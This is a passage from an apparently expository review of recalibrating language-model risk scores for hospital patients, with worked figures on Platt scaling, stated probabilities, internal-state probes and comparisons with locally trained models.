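Isotonic regression created ties that slightly lowered the AUROC, so the researchers preferred beta calibration overall. Ten patients is far below any recommended sample size for fitting its three parameters. The calibration curve averaged over the nine training samples was reasonable, but the individual curves varied widely, and a hospital would have only one of them. Using 50 patients instead of ten raised the average net benefit only slightly but made the result depend much less on which patients were sampled. The recalibrated language models also had a higher net benefit than the conventional models, but the researchers had not recalibrated the conventional models, so the comparison doesn't establish an advantage for the language models.

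### An error that was almost entirely a shift

The diabetes screening system *DIASENTINEL* shows recalibration under easier conditions, with a fine-tuned model, one outcome and a single hospital in Taiwan. Platt scaling lowered the held-out patients' average score to 0.060, matching the share who developed diabetes within a year. The fitted slope was almost exactly 1, so temperature scaling, the usual remedy for overconfidence, would not have helped, although the developers describe the raw scores as overconfident.

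The developers also checked the three groups into which the system sorts patients.

| Group | Patients | Average corrected risk | Developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (0.056 or more) | 1,619 | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Medium risk (0.035 to 0.056) | 1,184 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Low risk (below 0.035) | 2,179 | 2.4% | 2.2% |

The match is close, though three groups make a coarse check. The highest scores look less reliable. In another of the paper's tables, 131 (17.5%) of the 750 patients with a raw score of at least 0.562 developed diabetes. The published shift and slope turn a raw score of 0.562 into a risk of 21%, so all 750 should have had a recalibrated risk at least that high. The same calculation would put the high-risk group's average at 12.8% or more, rather than the published 11.5%, so the published figures are not quite consistent.

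Recalibration could not add information that the model lacked. On the final test set of 2,491 patients, the model's Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.054, while predicting a 6% risk for every patient gives about 0.057. XGBoost, recalibrated the same way, scored 0.053.

Too many diabetes cases in the training sample could explain the shift, but the paper's text does not give the share of training patients who had diabetes. It calls the two groups of test patients "cases" and "controls", terms common in studies that select patients by outcome, but this is only weak evidence that the training sample had too many cases. When a developer reports the training share, users can calculate the expected shift from the formula for a change in prevalence and compare it with the fitted shift. A large difference would suggest that something else is wrong.

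### Other hospitals and other tasks

A correction fitted in one place may not hold in another. The best evidence from patients comes from a different kind of model. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026, *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*) trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from vital signs and laboratory results in the first 48 hours of intensive care. The training batches had equal numbers of deaths and survivors, so the raw scores were much too high, with ECEs of 0.17 to 0.19. Platt scaling, fitted on about 3,000 separate patients from the same Boston hospital, reduced the ECE to between 0.010 and 0.015. The calibration slope was between 0.90 and 0.98 in all three test groups, including patients treated up to six years later than those used for fitting.

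The researchers then applied the model and its correction, unchanged, to 54,696 patients at 205 other American hospitals. The average predicted risk was still nearly right, with a calibration intercept of −0.08, but the slope was 0.72, so high risks were overestimated and low risks underestimated. The corrected scores implied that a patient with a risk of 0.50 had 19 times the odds of death of a patient at 0.05. At a slope of 0.72, the true ratio was about 8. A hospital that compared only its average score with its death rate would have missed this error.

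Part of the cause was probably missing information. The Boston hospital recorded a coma score for 99% of patients and lactate for 68%, compared with 65% and 36% at the other hospitals. The AUROC fell from about 0.89 to 0.81. A model that ranks patients less well should give less extreme risks, and a correction fitted in Boston cannot adjust for this. The old correction still cut the Brier score at the outside hospitals from 0.174 to 0.088, compared with 0.105 for a constant prediction.

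No comparable study has recalibrated a language model at one hospital and then tested it at others. The problem could be worse for language models, because they read notes, and hospitals differ in how they write notes as well as in what they measure.

Corrections also transfer poorly between sets of medical examination questions, where the score is the model's confidence in its answer. Lee and colleagues fitted one temperature on training questions from MedQA, a set of American licensing questions with five options. It raised the ECE from 0.028 to 0.038 on a four-option version of the same questions, and from 0.071 to 0.112 on DiagnosisArena, which asks for the diagnosis in published case reports. On NEJM, a set of diagnostic cases, the ECE barely changed, from 0.063 to 0.061. The temperature even raised the error slightly on MedQA's own test questions, which were already well calibrated,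 so the correction only added noise from the fitting sample.

### When to fit the correction again

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for studies that span several hospitals, repeats the advice to measure a model's performance in new patients before updating it. If the average risk is wrong but the slope is near 1, a new shift is enough, and if the slope is well away from 1, Platt scaling is needed. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* adds that a shift is usually insufficient for models developed on small samples, because they tend to be overfitted and give risks that are too extreme. A fine-tuned language model may have the same problem.

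A single curve cannot correct an error that differs between kinds of patients, as it did between pancreatic cancer and lymphoma in Zhan and colleagues' study. The hospital can fit a separate shift for each large group, if each has enough deaths. To correct more than that, it would have to change the model itself, for example by training it on patients' outcomes, and then validate it as a new model.

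The correction is fitted to scores from one procedure, so changing the prompt, model version, worked examples or rule for reading the answer can invalidate it. In Zhan and colleagues' study, rewording the prompt nearly halved the share of patients predicted to die. A hospital that had fitted a shift to the first prompt and kept it after switching to the second would have subtracted too much and underestimated its patients' risks. The AUROC would not have revealed the error, because it measures only how well patients are ranked, and the second prompt ranked them better.

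A new model version has the same effect. MedJev and its parent, Qwen3.5-9B, answered the same questions in the same format, but their raw ECEs for death in hospital were 0.286 and 0.426, so a correction for one would be wrong for the other. It therefore helps to freeze everything that affects the score and record what was frozen. Lee and colleagues identify their inference code by a checksum, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Bigan and Dufour used a dated version of GPT-4o, but a hospital can freeze a commercial model only as long as the provider keeps that version running.

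If a hospital keeps the records and outcomes it used for the last correction, it can refit after a planned model update without waiting for new outcomes. It can run the new model on the same patients, fit a new curve to some of them and check it on the rest before any doctor sees a score. Changes in the patients are harder to correct for because the old records no longer represent them. When treatment improves or a hospital starts admitting sicker people, only recent outcomes can show how far the scores have drifted, and for 90-day mortality the most recent outcomes are always at least three months old.

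## Other ways to get a probability from the model

Recalibration corrects the scale of token probabilities but doesn't change how patients are ranked. It also needs a model that returns those probabilities, and many commercial models no longer do. A hospital could instead ask the model to write a percentage, train a classifier on the model's internal state, or use a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text. Any of these could rank patients better than the yes/no score and still be worse calibrated, so each should be tested for both ranking and calibration.

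### Asking for a percentage

A stated probability is a number that the model writes in its reply, such as "20%". Asking for one is different from asking a yes/no question, because for a patient with a 20% risk of dying, the best one-word answer is "no" but the best percentage is 20%. Doctors want the percentage, and any model can write one, with or without reasoning.

The main weakness of stated probabilities is that models write only a few different numbers. *TRIAGE* compared stated and token probabilities for death in hospital on the same 3,228 intensive care patients, with reasoning switched off.

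| | gpt-oss-120b, stated | gpt-oss-120b, token | Qwen3-14B, stated | Qwen3-14B, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different scores | 55 | 1,375 | 37 | 137 |
| Patients with the most common score | 37.0% | 2.3% | 32.9% | 2.3% |
| Patients with one of the seven most common | 75.3% | 10.5% | 86.5% | 14.0% |

Patients with the same score cannot be ranked against each other. If gpt-oss-120b's most common percentage were equally frequent among patients who died and patients who survived, it would tie 14% of the pairs that the AUROC compares. Ties also make treatment decisions sensitive to small changes in the treatment threshold. Moving the threshold from just below that percentage to just above it would change the treatment of 37% of the patients.

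### Stated and token probabilities on examination questions

Most direct comparisons of the two methods use questions with settled answers. Gu and colleagues tested six open models from 2024 on four sets of medical test questions and one set of questions about facts in 200 patients' notes, such as marital status and tobacco use. Every question had two options. Token probabilities had the higher AUROC in every combination of model and dataset except Llama 3.1 70B on the American licensing examination, and the gap was wider for small models. The stated probabilities mostly came in steps of ten percentage points. Models sometimes chose an answer and then gave it a probability below 50%.

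*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 American medical licensing questions. Each model had to reply with a letter and then rate its confidence in that letter from 0 to 100. The paper compared this rating with the raw probability of the letter using the AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher number than a wrong one. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.70 for the stated ratings and between 0.70 and 0.87 for the token probabilities, which did better for every model. GPT-3.5's typical rating was 100, although it answered only about 60% of the questions correctly.

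Token probabilities also had a lower Brier score than stated ratings for all nine models, but that does not make them well calibrated. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.89 would have scored 0.098, compared with 0.10 for its stated ratings and 0.09 for its token probabilities. Gemma 2 9B's token probabilities scored 0.35, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

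Both studies measured the model's confidence in its own answer, and the comparison can come out differently for uncertain outcomes. In the census study by Cruz and colleagues, most instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when they wrote a percentage than when the score came from token probabilities. A likely reason is that tuning pushes the answer word's probability towards 0 or 1, while the model can still write 30% or 40%. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on hospital patients, but neither method ranked the patients better than chance, so the study doesn't show which is better for models that can.

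### Stated probabilities for patients

The most encouraging calibration figures for stated probabilities come from *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026), a study of patients in a Turkish intensive care unit with bleeding from a burst artery in the brain. The outcome was delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain that typically develops 3 to 14 days after the bleed. The researchers did not use token probabilities. They entered each patient's data into ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Thinking, and asked for a risk category, the probability of the outcome as a whole-number percentage, and its confidence in the estimate. They did this three times per patient, each time in a new chat, with the data available by days 1, 3 and 5.

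| Data up to | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | −0.04 | 0.81 |
| Day 3 | 0.709 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Day 5 | 0.747 | −0.35 | 0.97 |

Of the 201 patients with a clear outcome, 60 (29.9%) had the complication. ChatGPT's Brier scores were 0.183 to 0.189. Giving everyone a risk of 29.9% would have scored 0.210, so ChatGPT did better than a constant prediction, even though it used no local data. By day 5, its odds were about 1.4 times too high, which is small compared with the errors in most of the uncorrected yes/no scores.

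The results call for caution, partly because 60 events are too few to estimate a slope precisely. The study also excluded patients who died before day 5, who were sicker on arrival. In 16 patients, the complication had already appeared by day 5, so some of the day-5 data came after the outcome. Excluding these 16 patients lowered the AUROC from 0.747 to 0.710. The complication was also common, which leaves less room for overestimation than an outcome that affects 3% of patients.

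Ay and colleagues also tested the effect of using coarser probabilities. Two specialists had predicted the outcome by choosing one of four ranges, such as 26–50%. When ChatGPT's percentages were sorted into the same ranges, its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.04 at each time point. With this drop, the finding that ChatGPT was no worse than the specialists no longer held on day 1.

ChatGPT's stated confidence was much less useful than its stated risk. The confidence averaged about 74% for correct predictions and 73% for wrong ones, and about a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of at least 75% were wrong. When the researchers repeated the same prompts for 20 patients, the confidence also varied more than the risk percentage, which changed by 3.9 points on average. A prompt should therefore ask for the probability of the outcome, and a program should not use the confidence in its place.

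*TRIAGE* tested the probabilities that models stated after reasoning, using five larger sets of hospital records. GPT-5.1 appears in only two rows because the data agreements for the other three sets forbid sending records to an outside company. The Brier score of the constant prediction can be calculated from the prevalence.

| Dataset and outcome | Prevalence | GPT-5.1 ECE | GPT-5.1 Brier | gpt-oss-120b ECE | gpt-oss-120b Brier | Constant Brier |
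|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012, death | 14.2% | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.263 | 0.185 | 0.122 |
| PhysioNet 2019, sepsis | 4.03% | 0.161 | 0.084 | 0.321 | 0.187 | 0.039 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 13.2% | – | – | 0.244 | 0.174 | 0.115 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 13.4% | – | – | 0.172 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| eICU, death | 17.6% | – | – | 0.196 | 0.165 | 0.145 |

GPT-5.1 did better than a constant prediction for death but much worse than one for sepsis, the rarer outcome. The percentages from gpt-oss-120b were worse than a constant prediction on all five datasets. Asking for a percentage does not give the model information about how common an outcome is, so stated probabilities need the same recalibration as token probabilities. A smooth correction is harder to fit to stated probabilities because most patients share a handful of values.

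When token probabilities are unavailable, the other option is to run the model repeatedly and count the answers. For gpt-oss-120b on the MIMIC-III patients, the share of ten runs that predicted death had an AUROC of 0.760 and a Brier score of 0.211, compared with 0.766 and 0.174 for a single stated percentage. Counting had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than the stated percentage only at about 30 runs per patient, so it takes about 30 times as much computation for a small gain in ranking.

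Stated percentages are also hard to improve by training. Fine-tuning has no true risks to use as targets, but reinforcement learning can reward the model for writing a number close to the outcome. Suppose the penalty is the squared error and a patient's risk of death is 20%. The average penalty is 0.16 for writing "20%" and 0.17 for writing "10%". The difference is only 0.01, while the penalty for writing "20%" for a single patient is 0.04 if the patient lives and 0.64 if the patient dies. Training has to detect that small difference in very noisy rewards, and, as *TRIAGE* points out, the model gets feedback only on the numbers it happens to write.

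### A classifier on the internal state

The yes/no score is already a kind of classifier, which explains what a trained one can add. A token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last internal state. If *h* is that state and *w* is the token's row of weights, the logit is w · h, and the log-odds of "yes" are

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = w(yes) · h − w(no) · h = (w(yes) − w(no)) · h = u · h.

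An example with only two numbers in *h* shows why it matters that nobody fitted *u* to patients' outcomes. If w(yes) = (1, 2) and w(no) = (2, −1), then u = (−1, 3). A patient with h = (1, 1) has log-odds of 2 and a score of 0.88, and a patient with h = (3, 1) has log-odds of 0 and a score of 0.50. If the first number had nothing to do with survival, the two patients would have the same risk, and the model would have ranked one above the other for no good reason. Platt scaling could not repair this, because it only multiplies u · h by a slope and adds a shift. A classifier trained on outcomes, often called a linear probe, replaces *u* with new weights *v*:

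log-odds of death = v · h + c.

It can therefore ignore the first number altogether.

Zhan and colleagues trained such a probe on Qwen3-8B's internal state for their cancer patients, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They pooled the eleven cancers because separate probes were unstable for the smaller groups. They chose the last of six layers by cross-validation, so the probe and the model's own answer are computed from the same numbers. The formula for *u* holds only approximately for their answer words, NEGATIVE and POSITIVE, because each has several spellings and the model writes punctuation first.

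On the test patients, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.868, against 0.858 for the answer probabilities. The paired difference was 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.017). Training the probe took 8,126 labelled records, including 1,303 deaths. For this model, prompt and outcome, the fixed weights that produce the answer probabilities were close to the best linear reading of the internal state.

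The fitted weights help more when the prompt is poor. In the development data, placing five similar patients before the note lowered the AUROC of the model's answer from 0.846 to 0.795, but a probe trained on the internal states from the longer prompt still reached 0.845. The internal states still held most of the information about the patient, but the fixed weights no longer extracted it. In Gao and colleagues' study, where the answer letters were no better than guessing, a classifier on Mistral-7B's internal state had an AUROC of 0.711.

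These comparisons cover only how well the methods rank patients by risk. Zhan and colleagues' probe would not give calibrated risks, because its training gave deaths and survivors equal total weight. With 1,303 deaths among 8,126 records, this multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by about 5.2. A hospital could correct this by subtracting 1.66 from the log-odds or by training without the weights.

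### Training for calibration, and its baseline

*CURA* changes the training loss to improve calibration. It uses BioGPT and two versions of BERT, which are older, smaller language models trained on biomedical or clinical text. It fine-tunes a model on discharge summaries with known outcomes, then freezes it and trains 32 small neural networks on the model's internal state. The average of their outputs is the predicted risk.

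The loss has two additions to the usual one. The first penalises the networks for being certain about patients they get wrong and uncertain about patients they get right. The second looks up the 100 or 200 most similar patients in the training data and pulls the prediction towards the share of them who had the outcome. The usual loss and the second addition together amount to replacing the recorded outcome *y* with a softer target,

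target = (y + w × q) / (1 + w),

where *q* is the outcome's frequency among the similar patients and *w* is a weight that is largest when their outcomes are mixed. In the main experiments *w* is never more than 0.01, so a survivor whose similar patients died 10% of the time would have a target of about 0.0005 instead of 0.

The table gives the results for BioGPT. "Standard" means the same 32 networks trained with the usual loss. The constant's Brier score again follows from the prevalence.

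| Outcome | Prevalence | AUROC, standard | AUROC, CURA | Brier, standard | Brier, CURA | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.852 | 0.892 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.621 | 0.641 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
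| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.587 | 0.594 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA lowered the Brier score for every outcome, roughly halving it for death within 7 days, and slightly improved ranking. But all five Brier scores are still worse than those from predicting the prevalence for every patient. This is probably because the study's usual loss gave more weight to errors on the rarer outcome, which pushes every predicted risk up, and CURA kept that weighting. CURA also rewards certainty about correct predictions. Since almost every patient survives, this pushes most predicted risks back towards 0, which may account for much of the improvement.

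The paper compares CURA with two ways of averaging several predictions, but not with Platt scaling. The scores carry a good deal of information (AUROC 0.892 for death within 7 days), so Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, would probably have beaten the constant prediction if fitted on separate patients.

### What decision models return

Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, takes a text and a list of questions about it and answers all of them at once. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of question. For a choice among up to 255 options, Jev returns a probability for each option. For a score, which places the text on a scale with two to ten described levels, it returns a probability for each level. For a yes/no question, it returns the probability of "yes".

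Jev also returns a confidence value with each choice. For K options it is

confidence = (K × largest probability − 1) / (K − 1),

which is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a choice between "dies" and "survives" gives 0.10 and 0.90, the confidence is 0.80. The patient's risk is 0.10, so a program that stored the confidence as the risk would be badly wrong.

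*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways that open decision models get their probabilities. Some add a trained output layer, called a decision head, to a language model, much like the classifier on the internal state. Others read the logits of the answer tokens. Deußer and colleagues used the second method to compare Jev with two ordinary open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each option a single-token code, such as A, B or Yes, and ran the model once. They then kept only the probabilities of the codes and divided them by their total. With two options, this gives the two-option score. The total had a median of 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, and was at least 0.93 for 99% of the questions, so the division changed the probabilities little.

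A decision model that reads logits therefore uses the same arithmetic as the yes/no method. If its probabilities are better, the improvement must come from its training, and Jev's training data are not public.

### Calibration on general tasks and on medical questions

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, using one fixed prompt template for each and no worked examples. Its probabilities for choices were well calibrated, but its yes/no probabilities, the closest equivalent to a patient's risk, were less reliable. One dataset had 116 short texts, some of them attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. Jev ranked these texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, but scored many of the attacks too low. At a cut-off of 0.5 it raised no false alarms but missed half the attacks.

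Choosing new cut-offs on 1,000 labelled examples also helped Jev find unfair clauses in terms of service. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clauses that are unfair with the share of unfair clauses that are flagged, rose from 0.50 to 0.75. This rise does not by itself show that the probabilities were miscalibrated, because even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the cut-off that maximises F1 for a yes/no question is half the best achievable F1. For a best F1 of 0.75, that cut-off would be 0.375, so 0.5 would be too high.

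Li and colleagues tested whether 18 decision models give the same answers when the options are reordered, and whether they detect when the correct option is missing. The model with the best overall performance ranked seventh on the two reliability tests combined. The two most reliable models, JevAny-27B and Jev 1.14, ranked eighth and sixth in performance. The order test counts an answer as stable if the model picks the same option. This is too lenient for risk, because a patient's score could move from 0.05 to 0.30 when the options are swapped and the answer would still be "no".

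MedJev's overestimates of the risk of death in hospital showed that good calibration on medical examination questions does not carry over to patients. Someone who knows enough medicine can answer an examination question from its text, but a patient's risk also depends on how common the outcome is in their hospital.

The usual figures for confident answers can hide this error. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.08 risk of dying, and 26 die. It answers "no" every time with a confidence of 0.92 and is wrong 2.6% of the time, less than the 8% its confidence implies, so it would look safe to a reader who checked only errors among confident answers. But the predicted risk is about three times the observed death rate, and a doctor with a 5% treatment threshold would treat all 1,000 patients.

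### Models trained on the hospital's own records

The obvious alternative to all of these methods is a conventional model trained on local patients with known outcomes. How well they compare with it depends partly on the kind of record. For discharge summaries, Zhan and colleagues trained logistic regressions for each cancer on 264 to 1,733 labelled records. Qwen3-8B, with no labelled records, ranked patients about as well. Its AUROC was 0.014 higher than that of a regression on word frequencies and 0.006 lower than that of a regression on numerical summaries of the notes produced by another language model. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

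The general models did clearly worse on lists of measurements. *TRIAGE* compared them with GRU-D, a 2018 neural network designed for measurements taken at irregular times, and with its own fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, both trained on thousands of labelled patients in each dataset. The figures are AUROCs, and the two general models stated their probabilities.

| Dataset and outcome | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.1 | GRU-D | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B |
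|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012, death | 0.812 | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| PhysioNet 2019, sepsis | 0.642 | 0.722 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.766 | – | 0.847 | 0.867 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 0.708 | – | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| eICU, death | 0.795 | – | 0.844 | 0.852 |

The gap between GPT-5.1 and GRU-D was 0.03 for death and 0.18 for sepsis. Fine-tuning closed the gap, but a language model fine-tuned on thousands of local outcomes is also a locally trained model. It took 167 milliseconds per patient, about a thousand times as long as GRU-D, though it also produces a written explanation for each score.

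The GPT models in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* also ranked patients less well than conventional models did. MedJev is an exception because it did better than conventional models at predicting death in hospital, probably because those models had only about 26 deaths to learn from, even with 1,000 labelled patients.

A language model does not always beat a simple bedside score. In the brain haemorrhage study by Ay and colleagues, a score for swelling on the admission scan had an AUROC of 0.716. ChatGPT was not significantly better at any of the three time points, even though it had far more data by day 5.

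Local training does not guarantee calibrated risks either. *TRIAGE* trained GRU-D and the other conventional networks on batches with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Sepsis had a prevalence of 4%, so a model that learned perfectly from such batches would overstate every patient's odds of sepsis by a factor of about 24. A hospital comparing a language model with a conventional one should recalibrate both on the same patients, because otherwise the comparison will mostly measure which model was worse calibrated to begin with.
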